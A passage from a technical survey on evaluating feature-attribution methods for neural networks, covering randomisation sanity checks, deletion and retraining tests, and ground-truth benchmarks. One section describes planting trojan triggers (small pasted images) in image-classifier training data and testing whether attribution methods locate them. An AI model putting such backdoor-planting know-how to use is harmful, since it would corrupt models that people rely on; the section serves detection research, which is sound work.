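*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a more recent paper by three independent researchers, argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. "Stable" means that the same ranking applies to every model that retraining with the same procedure could produce. "Complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to whether scores add up.

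A feature ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful if training can produce one model in which feature j has the higher score and another in which feature k does. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for the second model, where faithfulness requires k. The proof is valid, but the result is modest. It shows that one fixed ranking cannot match two models that score the features in different orders. It does not imply that an attribution is wrong about the model it was computed for.

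How much weight the theorem deserves depends on its assumption and on how far others can trust the rest of the manuscript. Caraker and colleagues checked their work in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, and the core theorem passed with no premise beyond that assumption. They ran this check themselves, and it cannot show that real training meets the premises. They concede that one step in their argument that real training always meets them is informal. Their numerical predictions rely on further axioms and fit poorly in places. For boosted trees with a correlation of 0.9 between two features, the idealised formula predicts that the model uses the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but the measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. The manuscript also wrongly says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness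 and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the sizes of the SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where two features cannot be separated. Averaging gives a more stable account of what the training procedure tends to learn from the data. But a rejected applicant was judged by one particular model, and the average can hide which of the two features that model used.

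## Tests that scramble the model or remove inputs

Researchers have no correct heatmap to compare others against, but they can check whether a heatmap behaves as a faithful one should. Destroying what a network has learned should change the map, and deleting the pixels the map ranks highest should change the output more than deleting other pixels. Both kinds of test run automatically, and researchers have used them to rank attribution methods. Much later work examines the tests themselves, because their results also depend on details that have little to do with faithfulness.

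### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether common saliency maps depend on the trained model at all. Their weight test works as follows:

1. Compute the map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
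4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original one.

They ran this test in 17 steps on Inception v3, a large photo classifier, and also on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion MNIST). Randomising one layer at a time and leaving the rest intact gave similar results.

In their label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

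The study used four measures of similarity between maps. The first two are versions of Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, with and without the signs of the scores. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of two images by their average, contrast and pattern. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

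The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. In the weight test, the maps from both methods stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such methods cannot help with tasks that depend on the model, such as finding out why it makes a certain mistake.

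For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signed rank correlation fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, as did SSIM, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Someone looking at the heatmap could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of the trained network.

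The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers and found that the image's structure dominates the product, especially for digits on a background of zeros. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) removed the multiplication from Integrated Gradients and repeated the weight test on an Inception network. Without the multiplication, SSIM was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on. The paper advises users to compare maps with and without the multiplier.

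A map can also show edges without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a single-layer network that applies one 3-by-3 filter across a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The slope at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In an even patch of sky, all the nearby ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel has the same slope. At the border of an object, the states differ, so the slope changes and the border appears in the map, even if the filter is random. This may be why some saliency maps look so much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no model.

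Researchers had already disagreed about how to treat the signs of attributions. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and others reported that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained ones, both visually and by measurement. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that Integrated Gradients passes the weight test if the maps keep the signs. The original finding still holds for a user who sees only a heatmap of absolute values.

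### Objections to the randomisation tests

The tests assume that the correct map for a random network differs from the correct map for a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld question this assumption in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map might highlight the digit for both networks. An attribution method would then fail the test even though both of its maps were correct.

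They therefore designed tasks that require the trained network to use specific parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged images from whole ones. In another, each image held a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. They also pasted together pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and based the label on only one of the two. On all these tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. On the tasks with several objects, its maps for the trained networks also highlighted the object relevant to the task.

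These results show that guided backpropagation responds to the model in some circumstances, but the evidence consists of example maps that Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye. The results also do not solve the practical problem with ordinary photographs. If a method outlines the same bird for a trained and an untrained network, the map may be correct for both, but a user cannot learn from it what training added. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but they argue that this requirement may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

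Results also vary with the type of data and model. Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied the weight test to BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify short texts as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients passed with and without the multiplier, and the median similarity between the original and later maps was close to 0. Language models represent each word by a long list of numbers, and the score for a word is a sum over that list. Positive and negative terms cancel in the sum, so the multiplier does not make the input visible in the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to models that locate objects in a picture, and highlights one, EfficientDet-D0, whose explanations pass.

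Binder, Weber and colleagues found that the weight test and removal tests rank methods in nearly opposite orders (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, 2022). Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph, one after another. The regions highlighted by guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation mattered much more to the output than those highlighted by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. In the weight test, guided backpropagation does worse than those last three methods.

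Binder and colleagues trace part of this gap to the similarity measure. For two matching patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of 0, which makes the factor tiny and the similarity close to 0. That is the best possible result in the weight test. A method that ignored the model and printed fresh noise every time would therefore pass easily. The slopes of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the gradient may owe part of its good result to its jitter.

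The other part of their explanation is that the test randomises layers from the top, leaving the lower layers as they were. If those lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after. Features that the lower layers detect strongly also tend to keep their influence. If one signal entering a random unit is ten times as strong as another and its contribution is positive, the weaker signal's contribution matches or exceeds it in only about 3% of random draws. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores after Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

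They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation changes a map, but that the size of the change should not be used to rank methods.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) randomises the model from the bottom layer upwards and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, which removes much of the noise in the maps. Maps from gradient-based methods then changed less under randomisation than in the original test, as one would expect if noise had inflated the earlier changes. The largest gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

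Efficient MPRT doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy H, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy once the whole network is random:

q = (H(map of random network) − H(map of trained network)) / H(map of trained network)

With this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. Hedström and colleagues included random scores as a control, which usually ranked last, though in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked lower. Entropy does not depend on where the scores are, so a map counts as unchanged even if all its pixels have changed places.

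Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each version of the test was. A reliable test's results should barely change when the input or the model is slightly disturbed, but change clearly when the disturbance is severe. On a scale from 0 to 1, individual scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. The averages over all 16 settings were 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. The two modified versions were slightly more reliable on average, but many of the differences are within the margin of error.

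The output of every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree when the weights changed, so every method passes if the test is yes or no. Passing rules out a map that ignores the model, but it does not show that the map is right. The plain gradient gave the loan applicant (0, 0), although the score had risen by one point from the baseline. Scrambling the loan model's weights from 1 and 2 to 0.2 and 0.3 brings the sum below the cap, and the gradient becomes (0.2, 0.3). The method passes because its output changed, but the original (0, 0) still doesn't show which inputs raised the score.

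### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests leave the model alone and change the input. A deletion test goes as follows:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a filler, such as zeros, grey or a blurred copy.
3. Run the model and record the probability of the original class, or the accuracy over many inputs.
4. Replace more features in order of rank, and plot the output against the share replaced.

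A steep early fall in the output suggests that the ranking put important features first. Researchers usually summarize the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. An insertion test starts from an input made only of filler and restores features from the top of the ranking down, and the output should rise quickly. Some researchers delete the lowest-ranked features first and check that the output falls little. With the same filler, this is the insertion test run backwards, since restoring the top 10% of an image produces the same picture as deleting the bottom 90%.

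In the loan example, these curves can't distinguish a ranking that puts savings first from one that puts the job first. Either feature alone reaches the cap, so the first deletion doesn't change the output. Both rankings give a deletion curve of 1, 1, 0 and an insertion curve of 0, 1, 1.

Suppose the model also receives the applicant's favourite colour, which it ignores, and the features are ranked job, colour, savings. In the insertion test, the job alone raises the score to 1 at the first step, which is a perfect result. In the deletion test, the score stays at 1 until savings, the last feature, is removed, which is the worst possible result. A ranking does well on insertion if its first few features are enough to produce the score, and on deletion if removing its first few features leaves no other set that is enough. These criteria differ when features duplicate each other, as neighbouring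 pixels do.

Both curves use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and others proposed in 2019, also uses their size. It takes many changes I to the input and compares the drop that the scores predict with the drop that occurs:

infidelity = average of ( Σ Iᵢ·aᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )²

Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe infidelity as a generalisation of completeness, which requires an exact match only for the change that turns the input into the baseline. Lower values are better. For the loan, suppose the changes are removing the job, removing the savings and removing both, all equally often. The Shapley values (1/2, 1/2) predict a drop of half a point for each single removal, although the output doesn't change, and correctly predict the drop when both are removed. Their infidelity is 1/6, compared with 5/27 for Integrated Gradients and 1/3 for occlusion. The minimum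 is 1/9, for the scores (1/3, 1/3). LIME gives these scores at one of its settings, and they do not satisfy completeness.

If the test removes only single features, however, occlusion's (0, 0) has an infidelity of 0, the best possible score. If it only removes both features together, every complete attribution ties for the best score. The ranking therefore depends on which changes the test makes, much as the scores depended on the choice of baseline.

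Infidelity also depends on the scale of a model's outputs, so comparing its values across models means little. Kokhlikyan and colleagues averaged it over ten images for Integrated Gradients on their Inception network. It was 2.8 for the trained network, 0.06 after they randomised only the last layer, and 12.7 million after they randomised a few more blocks. Lower infidelity normally counts as better, but the drop to 0.06 is not good evidence that Integrated Gradients explains the network better when its last layer is random.

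### Retraining after removal

If a classifier fails on a photograph with a tenth of its pixels painted grey, the missing pixels may have been important, or the model may have failed because the picture is unlike anything in its training data. ROAR (short for "remove and retrain") addresses this by training a new model on such pictures. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, replace the same share of top-ranked pixels in each, and train a new network from scratch on the modified images. If the attribution found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. They repeat the training five times for every method and every share, so the test takes a lot of computation.

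They first checked it on artificial data in which only a quarter of the features carried information. When they deleted the uninformative features before the others, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, as it should.

Hooker and colleagues found that, on large collections of photographs, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Of the methods they tested, only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did better. Both combine the slopes from many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the slopes, and VarGrad takes their variance.

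Integrated Gradients also did poorly in later experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but some other methods did better. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed when Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) chose the pixels. Accuracy fell much sooner with Grad-CAM and three other methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found Grad-CAM among the best, and notes that Integrated Gradients did poorly despite satisfying its axioms. Both papers introduced their own methods, which did well in the comparison.

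Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from its coarseness. Its heatmaps mark whole regions, whereas Integrated Gradients marks scattered pixels, which a network can often guess from their neighbours when they are removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* offers some evidence for this. Its own method came slightly behind Grad-CAM until the researchers smoothed its maps, after which the two performed similarly, even though smoothing adds no information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and its successor ROAD.

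Retraining also means that ROAR measures how well a new network can do without certain pixels, while the attribution describes the old network. In the simpler loan model, which used only the job, a correct attribution gives all the credit to the job. The past applicants with jobs were exactly those with savings, so a model retrained without the job column predicts equally well from the savings column. ROAR would count this against the correct attribution. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature is removed.

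The shape of the deleted area can reveal the correct label. If an attribution map marks exactly the pixels that make up a bird, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a network trained on such images can learn to recognise the hole. Its accuracy then stays high because the map located the bird precisely.

### Better fillers

ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and others proposed in 2022, goes back to testing the original model, so it needs no retraining, but it hides the deletions better. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where a whole patch is missing, its pixels depend on each other, so ROAD solves for all of them together. This leaves no sharp border that would reveal the mask's shape. But filling in pixels from their surroundings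 can also restore some of the evidence that the test was meant to remove.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, propose replacing each deleted pixel with the corresponding pixel from an adversarial copy of the input, meaning a copy with small changes designed to make the model fail. Their method, Adversarial Information Masking, makes this copy by adding a slight random disturbance to the input and then taking ten steps. Each step shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the model's error, within a fixed distance of the original. Hsieh and colleagues choose that distance so that the complete copy reduces the model to guessing.

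They compared this filler with zeros and with their own extension of ROAD's interpolation, on photographs, brain scans, sound recordings and EEG (electrical recordings of brain activity). For each attribution method they masked up to half of the features. If A₀ is the accuracy on intact inputs and A_all the accuracy with everything masked, they computed these averages over the steps of the test:

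loss = average of (A₀ − A_top) / (A₀ − A_all)

retention = average of (A_bottom − A_all) / (A₀ − A_all)

A_top is the accuracy after masking the highest-ranked features, and A_bottom is the accuracy after masking the same number of the lowest-ranked features. A good ranking should score high on both loss and retention. The table gives the results for images as loss / retention, averaged over three datasets and three networks.

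| Ranking | Zeros | Interpolation | Adversarial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.843 / 0.542 | 0.702 / 0.724 | 0.672 / 0.721 |
| Gradient | 0.826 / 0.484 | 0.713 / 0.711 | 0.667 / 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 / 0.788 | 0.800 / 0.783 | 0.724 / 0.808 |
| Random | 0.763 / 0.226 | 0.535 / 0.487 | 0.527 / 0.473 |

When the removed pixels are filled with zeros, a random ranking already causes about three quarters of the possible loss, which suggests that the networks are reacting to image damage in general. Scattered damage is especially harmful. Integrated Gradients causes the highest loss and Grad-CAM does no better than chance, but Grad-CAM is far ahead on retention, so which of the two looks better depends on the measure. With the other fillers, Grad-CAM leads on both measures.

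The adversarial copy is also not neutral, because its changes are calculated from the model's own gradients. The test therefore partly measures which parts of the input are easy to attack, and these may not be the parts the model relies on. The image results show no obvious bias towards gradients, since the plain gradient ranks last of the three real methods.

### How far the rankings shift

Researchers had doubted the rankings well before the new fillers appeared. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that faithfulness metrics could be statistically unreliable and inconsistent with each other. LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and others presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, scored 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics on several kinds of data and model, 7,560 combinations in all. It found a high risk that conflicting metrics would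 produce unreliable rankings. The best method overall was Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, although ROAR had placed Integrated Gradients no higher than chance.

The 2026 comparison by Hsieh and colleagues shows that changing the filler alone can change which method ranks as most faithful. They picked the most faithful method for images and for five kinds of audio and EEG feature. In all six cases, the adversarial copy led to a different choice from both zeros and interpolation. Some of these differences are trivial. For images, the adversarial copy led to the choice of SmoothGrad-CAM++, a smoothed relative of Grad-CAM, but its loss was 0.728 against Grad-CAM's 0.724, and the two methods had equal retention. The results for either method vary by more than 0.05 between datasets and networks.

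Other disagreements are large. On spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a sound change over time, the signed gradient had the highest loss of any method under interpolation (0.724), with a retention of 0.733. With the adversarial copy, its loss was 0.594 and its retention 0.402, about the same as for a random ranking (0.571 and 0.429). Depending on the test, an audio researcher could conclude from the same attributions that the gradient is among the best methods or that it is no better than a random ranking.

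Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two directions of masking rank attribution methods similarly. They measured the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and −1 a complete reversal. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was −0.62 with zeros, 0.49 with the adversarial copy and 0.76 with interpolation. Interpolation was the most consistent filler for all three ImageNet networks. But for EfficientNet-B0, one of those three architectures, its correlation fell from 0.82 on ImageNet to −0.02 on brain scans, where the adversarial copy reached 0.64. By their count, the adversarial copy was the most consistent filler in 30 of 48 settings, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8. They warn that consistency doesn't prove accuracy, because a filler that leaves evidence behind can also produce stable rankings.

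The paper's case that the adversarial copy is less biased is weaker. It relies on a third score, the average gap between A_bottom and A_top, which should be near 0 for a random ranking. By the paper's definitions, this gap must equal loss plus retention minus 1. The published figures for images fit this closely, but several for sound and EEG do not. When EEG time windows are replaced with zeros, the paper reports a gap of 0.126 for random rankings, which looks like a serious bias, but the loss and retention in the same table (0.521 and 0.460) imply a gap of −0.019. The paper does not explain the difference, and until someone does, the evidence of bias in those settings is doubtful.

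The networks in this comparison are all convolutional or similarly modest in size, and Hsieh and colleagues note that they have not tested transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They also suggest testing on data whose relevant features are known as a next step. Without such data, when two ways of filling in removed inputs disagree, we can't tell which is wrong.

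## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Some researchers build tests in which they know the relevant features in advance. They change a dataset so that a model can succeed only by using a certain mark, or they write the model's weights by hand. They then check whether an attribution method gives high scores to the features the model must be using.

The right answer in such a test has to be about which features the model uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the two can differ. A cancer centre stamps its X-rays with the time, and many of its patients have cancer, so the timestamp predicts cancer.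 A model trained on these images may use the timestamp, but if it relies on the tissue alone, a heatmap that doesn't highlight the timestamp is correct.

### Marks that a model has to use

To make sure that the model uses the mark, Zhou and colleagues make the rest of the image useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign the labels at random, so that nothing in the original picture predicts them.
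2. Alter every image that now has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others as they are.
3. Train a network and check that its accuracy is far above 50%, which it can reach only by using the alteration.
4. Measure the share of the attribution that falls on the altered region, and compare it with the region's share of the image.

More generally, if each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, no model that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy above max(r, 1 − r). The share in the last step is

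share = Σ |aᵢ| over the region / Σ |aᵢ| over the whole image

A random map gives the region a share of attribution equal to its share of the image's area, while a correct map gives it a share close to 1. The region includes every place where a mark could appear, even in unmarked images, because a model can also base its decision on the absence of a mark.

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images altered by blur, dimming, a colour shift, noise or a watermark. Of these networks, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on them, and none consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the altered regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% on regions that covered 40% of the image, so a pixel inside the region scored roughly three times as high as one outside it. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark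 better than its absence, so a heatmap for an unmarked image could easily mislead a user about the reason for the prediction.

The share should also rise during training as the network comes to depend on the alteration, but it rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people most need help finding the artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

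In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied r so that the bird itself predicted the label to some degree. They applied the Shapley formula to accuracy, with the mark and the rest of the image as the two players. For a perfect classifier, the mark's share is then at least 1.5 − r. SHAP is supposed to estimate Shapley values, but it followed the expected decline only for watermarks, not for the other alterations.

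The measure is strict, because many tiny scores can add up. If a watermark covers 5% of an image and every other pixel scores a twentieth as much as a watermark pixel, the watermark gets only 51% of the attribution, yet a viewer would spot it at once. A low share therefore doesn't always mean the heatmap is useless. A share that doesn't rise as the network learns to rely on the watermark is stronger evidence against the attribution method.

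For text, Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews with random labels and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifier reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. It had an attention layer, which weights the words before combining them, and people often read these weights as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%. Zhou and colleagues also tested classifiers that first select a few words and then predict from those alone. These selected the articles almost perfectly, but when only half of the articles in a review were informative, they sometimes selected the uninformative ones too. The study did not test SHAP or LIME on text.

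### Triggers hidden in image classifiers

A trojan is a hidden behaviour planted in a network through its training data, so that a certain trigger in the input produces an output chosen in advance. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted four trojans triggered by small pictures, including a smiley and a strawberry. They pasted each picture into one in every 3,000 training photographs, covering about 8% of the photograph. In testing, the triggers produced the chosen output for 92% to 98% of images.

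Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs containing triggers, using two networks. They measured the correlation between each map and a mask of the trigger's location. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, Shapley values estimated by sampling and two other methods that remove or shuffle features did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues report no such advantage for the remaining methods, which include Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation.

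Occlusion may have succeeded partly because each trigger is a compact patch, so removing it removes the whole cause of the output. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to struggle with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that act together. The loan applicant's job and savings act together, and occlusion gave both a score of 0.

### Networks built to specification

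In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour. They defined the expected scores by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually 0, and measured the mean squared difference between the expected scores and those a method produces. The table gives this error for five behaviours. Lower is better, and the columns have different scales. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline and passes the differences back to the input.

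| Method | One input cancels another | One input sets another's weight | Zero has a meaning | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

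All six methods were exact on a plain weighted sum, but all had difficulty when one input cancelled another's effect. Lee and colleagues give the example of a normal temperature, which lowers a patient's predicted risk of death unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In their network, the cancellation pushes hidden units into the flat part of the ReLU, where the slopes are 0, so the gradient-based methods give both inputs a score of 0. The sampled Shapley values did best because sampling many combinations of inputs reveals the cancellation.

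Gradient times input also failed when a value of 0 was informative, such as a heart rate of 0, because multiplying by an input of 0 always gives a score of 0. For the same reason, it gives a score of 0 to a black ball on a white background when black pixels are coded as 0.

The gap between KernelSHAP and the last row probably comes from using too few samples, an error that a user could reduce. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's errors to its use of a linear model to explain non-linear networks, but that can't be the whole explanation. With every combination of features included, KernelSHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values for any model, so it should match the last row. Some of the other errors may reflect a difference in definition. When one input sets another's weight, Shapley values divide the joint effect between the two, and this can count as an error if the expected scores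 divide it differently.

One test exposed a fault in how Captum, a popular attribution library, implemented DeepLIFT. Some inputs to the test network added the same amount to every logit, so they had no effect on the probabilities and should have received no attribution. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on this network, while the other methods in the table had 0. Captum had applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, but DeepLIFT's designers had intended it for the logits. When the step was applied to the logits, the error fell to 0.

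### Suspected and unknown spurious features

In all these tests, the researchers knew which features to check. A developer checking a new model may suspect that it relies on a particular feature, or may have no idea what it relies on.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed all the birds in a dataset against a sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. Maps from most of the 15 attribution methods had a similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70 with a mask of the background. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that had beaten random rankings in the remove-and-retrain test, scored below 0.08. They scored highest (0.89 and 0.98) against a second mask, which was weighted by each method's own map of the empty background. This second comparison favours a method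 that treats the background consistently, even if it marks little of it.

Zhou and colleagues dispute the assumed right answer. They found that a network trained on this dataset could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone or both. A network that correctly classifies empty backgrounds can therefore use the background, but it may still use the animal too.

The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. The table gives the median ratings.

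| Map shown | Normal model | Relies on the background | Trained with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model trained with wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. For the model that relied on the background, most participants noticed that the map did not highlight the part they expected, but some still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the median recommendation was the same as for the normal model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might use the maps more when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

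A second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), separates known from unknown features. The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and tied one class to a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class and counted how many the network then reassigned to it. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of the images switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

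When the tag was in the image, the maps of the spurious networks highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to a mask of the tag was 0.65 to 0.67 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But maps of the normal networks, which ignored the tag, also resembled the mask, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map matched the mask better (0.76) than the spurious network's did (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it. None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on blur.

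The 2022 study compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the tag, to imitate a developer who doesn't know about it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning, but their results only partly support this. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, a level of similarity they class as weak, so the maps did differ. A developer would still have trouble using that difference, because she has only one network to look at and her images don't contain the tag.

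*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrated the same limit. It added a patch to training photographs and applied Grad-CAM to a test image that the network misclassified as a result. The heatmap could not show the patch because the test image did not contain it. The paper's own method scores pixels in the training images instead, and it gave the patch more weight as the network relied on it more.

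The 2022 study included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some were warned about possible spurious signals. People who saw only the predictions of a network that relied on a spurious signal gave it a median rating of 4. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median to 3, whether or not people had been warned, so the maps raised doubts but did not lead people to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on concepts the user names.

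*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable. According to its full title, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score that can be compared across types of explanation, unlike the measures in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. But even if the maps contain information about an unknown signal, a person still has to recognise it.

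For a suspected feature, there is a more direct test than a heatmap. A developer can add the tag to images, or remove it, and see whether the predictions change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct queries of this kind because, in the worst case, attribution scores are no better than guessing. Text offers a similar check without any editing. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for training examples in which a cue is present but the label contradicts it. If a director's name appears mostly in positive film reviews, for example, the informative cases are the negative reviews that mention the name. The method computes how often the model wrongly calls them positive:

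r = P(model predicts the cue's label | cue present, true label different)

If r is significantly higher than the same rate for texts without the cue, the model probably relies on the cue. Attribution has the advantage that it can suggest a feature nobody had thought to test.

### Shortcuts that attributions exposed

Researchers call a model a "Clever Hans" when it solves a task through an unintended cue, and attributions have suggested that some models do this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces.

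The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined a classifier whose heatmaps highlighted a copyright tag at the edge of horse photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had this tag. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on it by editing images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it labelled the car a horse.

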